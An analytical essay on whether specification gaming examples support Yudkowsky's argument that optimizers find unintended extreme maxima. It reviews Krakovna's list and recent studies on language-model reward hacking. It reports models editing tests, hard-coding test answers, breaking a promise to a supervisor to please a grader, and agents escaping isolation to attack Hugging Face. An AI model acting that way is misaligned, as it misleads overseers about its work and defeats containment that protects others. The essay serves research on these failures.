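# Victoria Krakovna's specification gaming examples as evidence that optimizers find unintended maxima

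## The list of examples and the claim it is cited for

Since April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of AI systems that did what their designers literally asked for but not what the designers wanted. A boat in a racing game circles to hit bonus targets and never finishes the race. A program meant to repair a sorting routine makes it output an empty list, which counts as sorted. Some writers present such cases as evidence for an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a strong enough optimizer will tend to settle on a solution so odd that its designers never pictured it.

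Most systems on the list work towards an objective, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In evolutionary search, a computer generates many candidate designs, scores each with a "fitness function", discards the low scorers and makes altered copies of the rest, over many generations. Both are optimizers, processes that search for high-scoring solutions. The designer's intentions affect the search only through the specification, which here means everything that defines success for the system, including the reward or fitness function, the training environment, the tests and any instructions.

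In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People who work on language models mostly call this reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) use that name in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* and cite the 2020 work for the observation that the behaviour occurs across many environments and algorithms.

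The word "gaming" is slightly unfortunate because, as a reader of Krakovna's page objected, it suggests a system that knows what the user wants and decides to cheat. The definition requires neither. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, where a model takes unintended actions that score well, from reward seeking, where a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that. The circling boat is an example of hacking without seeking, since it has no concept of reward. Yudkowsky's argument also requires only a search that ranks options by score, not a machine that schemes.

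### How the list grew

Krakovna assembled the list from existing collections by Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and the writer Gwern Branwen, and from a collection of evolutionary computing anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues. She put the cases into a single spreadsheet with a common format, opened a form for submissions, and decided herself what qualified. She required each entry to be clearly a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution.

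That test makes the list good for finding cases of gaming but useless for estimating how often it happens, because nobody submits the runs in which an agent learned the intended behaviour.

The list had 30 entries at launch. When Krakovna later reviewed its reception, contributors had added another 20, and she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it in total. In April 2020 the list had about 60 entries. Hadshar (2023) puts the number at over 70 in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*.

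Two unofficial copies suggest how the list's contents changed. *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The other copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. If both are accurate, nine entries were added and two removed, and six of the nine additions concern language models. Some of those six are less clear examples than the boat. A model that invents scientific papers may be gaming its training objective, or it may just lack the information. A researcher Hadshar interviewed raised the same doubt about language models' false statements in general.

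The list is still in use. A March 2026 copy of Krakovna's page in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* still invites submissions, and Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, a blog post from August 2026, opens with three of the entries. The list is no longer the biggest collection. The project behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, from sources such as software issue trackers and discussion forums. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. The reports are unverified user complaints, whereas most of Krakovna's entries point to a paper, a video or a developer's own account.

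### The 2020 DeepMind post

The closest thing to an official interpretation of the list is a post that Krakovna and colleagues built on it. Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues say this is good news for someone testing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to get the score. They put it on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished Go experts and helped beat Lee Sedol. The two cases differ in whether the specification was right. They admit that they have no objective way to tell a desirable surprise from an undesirable one.

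They trace gaming to several causes. One is reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress along the way because it reaches the final goal too rarely to learn from it. Shaping is harmless if it is "potential-based", meaning that each state has a fixed value and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, a loop back to the start then earns nothing. The boat's bonus targets rewarded it again on every lap, so circling became the best policy.

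Another cause is an incomplete final goal. For the Lego task, the designers also needed to require that the block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Learning the reward from human judgements avoids writing out such conditions but introduces other errors. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, and the evaluators thought it had succeeded.

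The remaining causes are mistaken assumptions by designers. They may assume that a simulator's physics is sound when it has bugs, and the authors expect similar failures outside simulators. Designers may also assume that the agent cannot affect the specification itself. For example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users' preferences could raise its score by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The authors call this reward tampering.

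The post ends with three open challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain (or building agents that correct them instead of exploiting them), and preventing tampering. Krakovna and her coauthors expect all three to get harder. They argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer intended. They give no measurements to support this argument.

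### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was making his argument years before the list existed. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, which means finding patterns that let it describe its observations more briefly. Schmidhuber expected such a machine to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI would gain more by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The stream would look like noise until the key was revealed and would then compress to almost nothing, so the machine would make an enormous gain without learning anything about the universe.

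Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI alignment, turns this exchange into a general schema. Let *U* be the score given to the machine and *V* the designer's own standard of goodness. The designer considers a set *N* of possible policies and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected score:

π₁ = argmax E[*U* | π], for π in *N*

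Since π₁ is also good by *V*, a machine that maximizes *U* looks like a fine idea. But the machine searches a larger set *M*. That set contains π₁, and it also contains some π₀ for which

E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁], while E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁].

So the machine picks π₀. In Schmidhuber's case, π₁ stands for doing art and science, and π₀ stands for the encryption device. The entry also suggests, as a guess, that designers miss such options because people looking for ways to achieve a goal look for ways they would like, and so don't think of π₀.

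Adding options to *M* can never lower the highest available *U*, but it can lower the *V* of the option that achieves it by any amount. A system may therefore pass tests throughout development because π₀ is out of its reach, then adopt π₀ once it becomes more capable.

The argument so far doesn't establish what π₀ looks like, and it could be a dull shortcut. Yudkowsky also hypothesizes that for most objectives we might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an extreme of the space of solutions and looks weird to us, which he calls edge instantiation. The reason to expect this is an observation by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that an optimizer maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

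Yudkowsky's best-known illustration was an answer to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training AIs to make humans smile. A simplified version is a machine with one kilogram of matter and a score equal to the number of smiling faces it makes. If each face has mass *m* grams, the machine can make 1,000/*m* of them. It gets a thousand faces at one gram each and a billion at a millionth of a gram. The score rises as *m* falls, so it is highest when each face is as small as it can be and still count as one. The designer never mentioned size, but because the matter is limited, rewarding the number of faces also determines their size.

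Size becomes extreme in this example because the faces compete for matter, so their size affects the count. The hypothesis could fail if either the count or the score worked differently. If size had not affected the count, it could have taken any value at the maximum, including a normal one. If the score had also penalized faces for being unlike human ones, the best size might have been somewhere in the middle of the range. Edge instantiation therefore depends on people writing objectives that leave out things they care about, and on those things competing with what the objectives include.

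A machine can still prefer an extreme plan when its score is capped. Suppose it must fill a cauldron, and it gets 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns nothing, but a machine that maximizes its *expected* score is maximizing the probability of getting the 1, and that probability can always rise. If four buckets give 99.9% confidence, the machine can reach 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks or somebody tips the water out. It will build them, because doing so raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

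A further patch could have the machine accept any plan that scores above 0.999. This allows the modest plan but also the flood, and the machine may still choose the flood if another stage of its reasoning ranks plans by a different criterion. Yudkowsky concludes that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches, though he does not claim it is unsolvable. Part of the difficulty is that banning one bad solution tends to lead the search to a similar one, the "nearest unblocked strategy".

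### Who connects the two

Yudkowsky's own illustrations are thought experiments, and they expose a failure of imagination in people who propose goals for AI. The list's examples come from machines that actually ran. Krakovna and colleagues did not present them as experimental evidence for Yudkowsky's case, and they mention neither him nor edge instantiation. When Krakovna describes what the list has been good for, she cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That is a weaker idea, because it predicts that a target and its purpose will diverge, but not whether they will do so at a weird extreme.

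Other sources connect the examples to the claim more directly. Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (2023), an explanatory video that draws on the DeepMind post, is billed as a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". Hadshar uses the list in a review of the case for existential risk. She calls the evidence for specification gaming strong but says it remains unclear whether gaming will become extreme enough to threaten humanity's future. She cites theoretical work, including Nick Bostrom's, for the idea that it might. Several of the six existential risk researchers she interviewed told her that the empirical evidence so far was only a small part of their reasons for worrying about AI systems that seek power.

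The wider debate does not depend on this link. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a six-premise case for catastrophe and deliberately avoids relying on models of machines as maximizers of a utility function. A reader could reject edge instantiation and still have to answer that argument.

Yudkowsky's worry contains four claims, and a case that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others. A long run of odd results is therefore not enough to support the whole worry.

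1. **Existence.** Optimizers do find options that their designers had not considered, that score higher than the intended solution, and that are worth much less. A single well-documented case is enough.
2. **Extremeness.** These options tend to lie at a weird edge of what is possible, with some neglected variable pushed to its limit. An ordinary shortcut does not count.
3. **Growth with capability.** With the specification held fixed, a stronger optimizer, or one with more options open to it, ends up further from what the designer wanted. Single anecdotes cannot establish this, because it takes a comparison between weaker and stronger systems on the same task.
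4. **Resistance to patches.** When designers rule out the bad solution, the next-best one is usually bad too, and simple corrections keep failing in this way. The evidence has to include what happened after the fix.

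## Checking what each example shows

Most entries on the list are a sentence or two long, which is rarely enough to tell what they support. A case supports existence only if the unintended solution beat the intended one on the score the designers set. It supports extremeness only if the search also drove some neglected quantity, such as size or force, towards a limit because the score kept rising in that direction. Without this link to the score, nearly any case would qualify, since in hindsight one can always find a quantity that ended up very high or very low.

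The short descriptions can also be misleading, so it helps to check them against the original papers. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent in the Atari game Road Runner that kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. The researchers who ran the experiment instead explain that dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points.

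### The boat race

The circling boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean good racing, but their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It did this while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

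According to the post, the boat earned more by circling than anyone can earn by completing the course in the normal way. This comparison supports the existence claim. The agent also scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, but that figure would not be enough on its own, because the humans were presumably trying to win the race and average players may be far from the best possible score.

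The boat example is weaker evidence that optimizers push neglected features to extreme values. No feature of the boat or the course did so, unless one counts the finishing time, which could be called infinite because the boat never finishes. The lagoon was a good place to collect points, and a human player who cared only about points might well have ended up there too.

### Lego stacking

The main example in the DeepMind post, a robot arm that flips a Lego block, is much weaker evidence. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. Suppose both blocks have height *h*. The bottom face is at height *h* when the red block sits on the blue one, and also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Both solutions earn the same reward, and the arm learns to flip the block only because that solution is easier to find.

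The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), describes a different reward: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a completed stack. The agent flipped the brick because the program calculated the 0.25 grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

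With those values, the flip earns much less than stacking. The agent collects reward at each of an episode's 150 steps, so the grasping reward can total at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, while policies that reliably stack earn more than 100. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the flip appeared while the team was still designing the reward, and they don't report the values they were using then.

Popov and colleagues also found that some agents held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. These agents were stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than any close to it but not the best overall. Flipping the brick looks like the same kind of failure. If so, the agent failed to find the maximum its designers intended, rather than finding one they hadn't foreseen.

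### Creatures bred for speed

In 1994 Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes his attempt to breed creatures that could move over land. The fitness function was average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

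Geometry explains why selection favoured height. When a uniform pole of height *h* topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves *h*/2 sideways. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of *h*/20, so a pole twice as tall scores twice as much, as long as it still lands in time. The fitness function had no term for height but still rewarded it, much as counting smiling faces rewards making them small.

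This is a case of extremeness, but the evidence for existence is thinner because Lehman and colleagues give no scores for creatures that walked under the same rules. They say that falling was *simpler* to discover than walking, not that it scored higher. A later experiment by Peter Krcah supports both claims. He bred creatures to jump and scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some evolved into a long pole with a heavy head, kicked off and turned over in the air, and scored nearly ten times as high without jumping.

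### Sorting more of the entries

The table groups eleven more entries by type of failure. The details of the lens, carbon atoms, Q\*bert, aircraft and empty list examples come from Lehman and colleagues, and those of the Road Runner example come from *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2017). The other rows are based only on the brief descriptions in *Specification Gaming Examples*, so their verdicts are more tentative.

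| Type | Entry | Score | What the system did | Did it beat the intended solution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme value | Pancake thrower | Time the pancake stays off the ground | Threw it as high as possible | Doubtful; see below |
| Extreme value | Long legs | Reaching a goal, with freedom to redesign its body | Grew extremely long legs and fell forward onto the goal | Unclear |
| Extreme value | Thick lens | Optical performance | Designed a system with a lens over 20 metres thick | Yes, beating two well-regarded families of designs by a factor of two |
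| Extreme value and simulator bug | Carbon atoms | Low energy | Put every atom at the same point in space | Very probably |
| Extreme value and simulator bug | Aircraft landing | Low stress on aircraft and pilot | Applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero | Yes; real braking always causes some stress |
| Game bug | Q\*bert | Game points | Triggered a fault that kept awarding points | Yes; nearly a million points, against a previous best of about 24,000 |
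| Game bug | Montezuma's Revenge | Game points | Stayed in the treasure room collecting points | Yes; the supply was unlimited |
| Plain loophole | Empty list | Number of tests passed | Returned an empty list instead of sorting | No, a tie |
| Plain loophole | Bicycle | Progress towards a goal, with no penalty for retreating | Rode in circles around the goal | Probably |
| Local optimum | Elevator Action | Game points | Stayed on the first floor killing the same enemy | Almost certainly not |
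| Local optimum | Road Runner | Game points | Died on purpose to replay level 1 | Not against a competent player |

The examples strongly support the claim that unintended maxima exist. The lens and Q\*bert examples both include scores, and either would be enough to support the claim without the boat example. The examples also give some support to the claim that these maxima are extreme, but in two of the five extreme cases the search also exploited a fault in the simulator, so those results are partly due to incorrect physics.

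Returning an empty list only ties with properly repairing the sorting program, since both pass every test. It is therefore specification gaming but not an unforeseen maximum in the strict sense. A tie is still a problem in practice, because the score doesn't favor the correct solution and a search will usually reach the simpler one first. But when both score the same, more optimization doesn't by itself push a system from the correct solution to the loophole.

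The pancake-throwing robot may not have found a maximum either, though it looks like the clearest extreme on the list. However high the robot throws the pancake, it eventually lands. If time in the pan also counts as time off the ground, a robot that kept the pancake there would do better. Throwing hard may just be easier to learn than catching.

The Elevator Action and Road Runner examples are a bigger problem for anyone who uses the list to support Yudkowsky. His argument is about machines that are good at finding high scores, and these agents were bad at it. Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner trick a local optimum "that a human gamer would never be stuck in". The trick is worthwhile only because level 2 takes a long time to master. A stronger agent would presumably play level 2, as the designers wanted.

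The Elevator Action entry comes from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), which also shows how weak such agents were. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human world record 100%, Rainbow, then a leading algorithm, had a median score of 2.83% over 58 games. In Pitfall and Tennis, agents learned to do nothing because random exploration had brought them far more penalties than rewards.

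In cases like these, more capability should bring behaviour closer to the designer's intention, at least at first, but the improvement may not last. A better Road Runner agent might later find a fault like the one in Q\*bert, which had gone unnoticed through decades of play. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this by varying the capability of agents in four environments with faulty rewards. More capable agents often got more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. This is evidence that specification gaming grows with capability, whereas an agent stuck on the first floor in Elevator Action is not.

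### Whether maxima have to be extreme

Linear programming is the cleanest theoretical argument for extremeness. Suppose a plan is a list of *n* quantities, x₁ to xₙ, and its score is a weighted sum:

*U* = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Suppose also that the limits on the quantities are linear inequalities that enclose a bounded polyhedron. Every point in the polyhedron is a weighted average of its corners. Because *U* is linear, the score at any point is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So at least one corner attains the maximum. A corner is about as extreme as a plan can get, because at least *n* of the limits are binding there.

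The theorem doesn't extend to objectives in general. A pancake thrown straight up at speed *v* returns to the same height after 2*v*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the score is airtime for a single throw, it rises in a straight line with *v*, and the best throw is the hardest one the motor allows. Now subtract a penalty of *kv*² for violent throws. The score becomes

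*U* = 2*v*/*g* − *kv*²

and it peaks at *v* = 1/(*gk*). With a large enough *k*, that is a gentle toss well within the motor's range.

The penalty is there only because somebody thought of it. Even a nonlinear score can favor extremes if it keeps rising as some neglected quantity grows. In a task with hundreds of neglected quantities, one such quantity is enough to make the best plan extreme in some respect. This is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it is much weaker than the theorem, which puts the solution at a corner rather than just against one limit.

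A corner can also be ordinary and useful. A haulage firm that minimizes its costs may get a plan that fills every lorry to the legal limit, and be very happy with it. The theorem locates the maximum within the permitted region but doesn't show whether anyone would like the result.

### The missing denominator

Even if every entry passed both tests, the list would leave out the runs that went as planned. The collection by Lehman and colleagues also leaves out such runs. They asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as "greatest hits".

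This gap doesn't weaken the claim that unforeseen maxima exist, but it does weaken the claim that they *tend* to be extreme, which depends on the proportion that are. We can't work out that proportion from the list, even for its own entries. The list also probably has a larger share of extreme cases than specification gaming as a whole, because people submit funny or bizarre stories, and a creature that grows into a tower and topples over makes a better story than a program that skips a test.

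Researchers usually treat these results as a nuisance, fix the bug and carry on, and Lehman and colleagues say that most have never been published. There are therefore many more cases than any list includes, but we can't infer from this how often they occur. Clark and Amodei say that an imperfect proxy often works well.

Some surprises, like AlphaGo's Move 37, are improvements. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected them to adopt a well-known steering scheme. Many spun towards the light instead. The spinning robots handled high motor speeds and hardware differences better, and were less likely to get stuck in corners. To judge how often surprises are bad, researchers need to count failures over a known number of attempts. They now have such counts for some language models.

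### Whether trained systems seek maxima

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that was followed by reward, but it does not reinforce behaviour the agent never tries, however well that behaviour would have scored. Training therefore produces a set of habits that led to reward, which need not include searching for higher scores. On this view, Yudkowsky's description of a machine that picks the top-scoring option from everything it could do may not apply to trained systems at all.

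The Lego experiments show that whether an agent finds the highest-scoring behaviour can depend on what it tries during training. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the intended behaviour scored highest, but the agents never learned it. The team then kept the same reward but started each training episode partway through a successful attempt, and every agent learned to stack within a million steps.

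The objection is weaker for a planner that compares options by their predicted score before acting, because it can choose an action it has never taken. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether training can turn a set of habits into a system that aims for a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Ordinary tests can't reveal this dependence, because a model aiming for a high score and one aiming to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

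The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, got around this by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers some feature *f* and that another party, such as the developer or the users, prefers its opposite. For the other copy the preferences were swapped. If *R* is how often a copy's output has the feature, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, the measure is

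*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

A large positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preference over the second party's. The second party is necessary because a helpful model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They began with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on. When the documents gave two other parties opposing preferences, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

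A higher-stakes test used a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then can't finish the job without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

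Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organization, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

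The o3 trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. Still, the results count against a strong reading of Turner's objection, which holds that trained systems only repeat behaviour that was rewarded before. A late o3 checkpoint will change its behaviour based on what it has come to believe about the grader, which makes it more like the machine in Yudkowsky's argument. But the models had already learned from the documents which of two options would score well. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether a model would search a large space of options for the highest score, or whether the option it found would be extreme.

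## Judging the objection that the examples are toy cases

A boat in a video game and a creature built from blocks don't look much like the systems that companies deploy, so a sceptic can raise two objections. The bug objection is that the agents exploited simulator faults that real settings don't have. The scale objection is that small agents on small tasks tell us little about capable systems.

Krakovna and colleagues raise the bug objection without attributing it to anyone. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), who study gaming themselves, make a mild form of the scale objection in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They complain that earlier tests of language models tend to be narrow, "toyish and unrealistic", or closed to outsiders, but they took this as a reason to build better tests rather than to dismiss the problem.

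### Bugs in simulators

In the DeepMind post, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues grant that such a case may seem irrelevant to real deployments, but argue that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the simulator's physics, not the simulator bug itself. The designer of a real traffic-routing system might likewise assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. Designers mostly don't make such assumptions consciously, and will likely make more of them as tasks get more complex.

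The traffic example is a good argument that the same kind of mistake can happen outside a simulator. But the example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that an agent would find the flaw. An agent in a simulator can make millions of attempts, which real infrastructure seldom allows. The argument is also weaker for physical tasks, such as those with real Lego bricks, because real physics has no bugs to exploit.

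But the bug objection doesn't apply to much of the list. Only four of the eleven entries in the earlier table involve a bug, and the circling boat didn't exploit one. The Q\*bert bug was in a commercial game, not in a simulator that researchers had written.

In July 2026, agents exploited real infrastructure. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat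 were still trying to get a passing score on tasks that were usually impossible, which the benchmark's developers had included by mistake.

The incident fits the 2020 argument closely. The people who designed and ran the test wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated and that every task had a solution. The reply to the bug objection therefore no longer depends on a hypothetical traffic system, although the agents' incentive still came from a test.

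### The evidence in 2023

In 2023 the objection that the examples are toy cases was fairly accurate. Hadshar found that most of the clear examples came from toy environments like the boat race. She also found a few deployed systems that had done harm, but no catastrophic case of specification gaming.

Her main example from deployment is an algorithm that screened patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict health costs as a proxy for illness. Because Black patients had unequal access to care, less money was spent on treating them, and the algorithm rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The bad proxy harmed real patients, but the case is weaker support for Yudkowsky, because the algorithm predicted costs as its developers intended and didn't search through possible actions and find a strange one.

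Hadshar also explains why a catastrophe would require an unusual combination. The flaw in the objective would have to be subtle enough that somebody would deploy the system where the stakes were high, but the system would then have to behave drastically differently from what they intended.

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* that year, Krakovna said she considered the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing cases from human institutions as well as the AI examples. She based about 40% of her view of AI risk on empirical examples and the rest on conceptual arguments. But she thought it was a judgment call whether a given case involving a language model was gaming or a capability failure. That caveat matters more now because most of the newer evidence is about language models.

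### Whether stronger systems game more

If specification gaming increases with capability, small agents understate the problem, so the objection about scale weakens the sceptic's case. Pan and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether it does. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid, then trained agents on each proxy and measured how well they did on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

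Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those cases the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks got larger. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp.

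Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 20 cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second, but everyone drives at 28 if another car merges. Merging then gives an average speed of 28. Leaving the car on the ramp gives

(20 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6

so the proxy favors it, even though the passengers in that car never arrive. This is also a case of extremeness, because the car's waiting time has no term in the proxy and grows without limit.

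The other four proxies caused no such harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks survived longer and also scored more points. Gaming therefore increased with capability under only some of the faulty rewards.

The sudden changes partly support the sceptic, because someone who had watched only the small traffic agents would have learned little about what the large ones would do. But the large ones behaved worse, so not knowing how capable systems will behave is no reason to expect them to behave well.

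Pan and colleagues' agents were tiny compared with a modern language model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested much larger systems. It took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. One version changed a single expected answer, and another added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The instructions told models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

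GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects in which one expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles altered in the same way. The more toy-like tasks produced far less gaming, although the models also had more tools on the larger tasks, so the difference may not be due to the tasks alone. When the software projects had conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

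More capable models generally cheated more. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Five of the eight settings in the suite built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues involve no programming. In one of these, a model acting as a salesperson can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a setting they class as coding, a model has to summarize an article whose file is empty, and has information that the grader will check little more than the format. Every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and the two Claude models least.

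Gaming rose after reasoning training in all four pairs of open models compared, by between 32% and 170% of the earlier rate. This training is a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems step by step. Part of the rise may reflect ability alone, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Giving a trained model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

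Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, got the opposite result for capability. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the difference between the two pass rates:

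Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden)

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The gap grew with task size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

Much of that gap may come from inability. One agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it had built each feature separately and the pieces didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately gaming, and that deliberate exploits were rare. On several tasks the gap hardly changed when they let the agents see tests that combined features, which suggests the agents couldn't do the work. This is the ambiguity Krakovna described, and it makes *SpecBench* weak evidence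 that stronger models are less inclined to game.

In one of the rare exploits, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language. It stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure picked the table because it had a higher visible score.

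This is not quite an unforeseen maximum, because a finished compiler would have passed all the visible tests, as the reference program does. The table outscored only the compiler that Codex had managed to write, so a stronger programmer would have had less use for it.

As the agents searched for more steps, the worst gaps often widened. So within one benchmark, a better model tends to have a smaller gap, but searching longer with the same model can increase it.

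The studies conflict less when grouped by whether honest work can earn the top score. In *SpecBench* it can, and a good enough programmer can earn it without a shortcut. In *ImpossibleBench* an honest model always fails the tests, however well it programs. The sales quota and the empty file work the same way, and the traffic proxy also ranked a bad policy above the intended one. Yudkowsky's argument is about objectives like these, where the intended solution doesn't score highest, and for them the evidence mostly supports the view that gaming increases with capability.

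This explanation is an inference from four studies that used different models and measures. It also doesn't account for the newer Claude models, which cheated less than their predecessor even when cheating was the only way to pass. A developer's training choices can evidently outweigh the effect of capability.

### More elaborate exploits, uncertain rates

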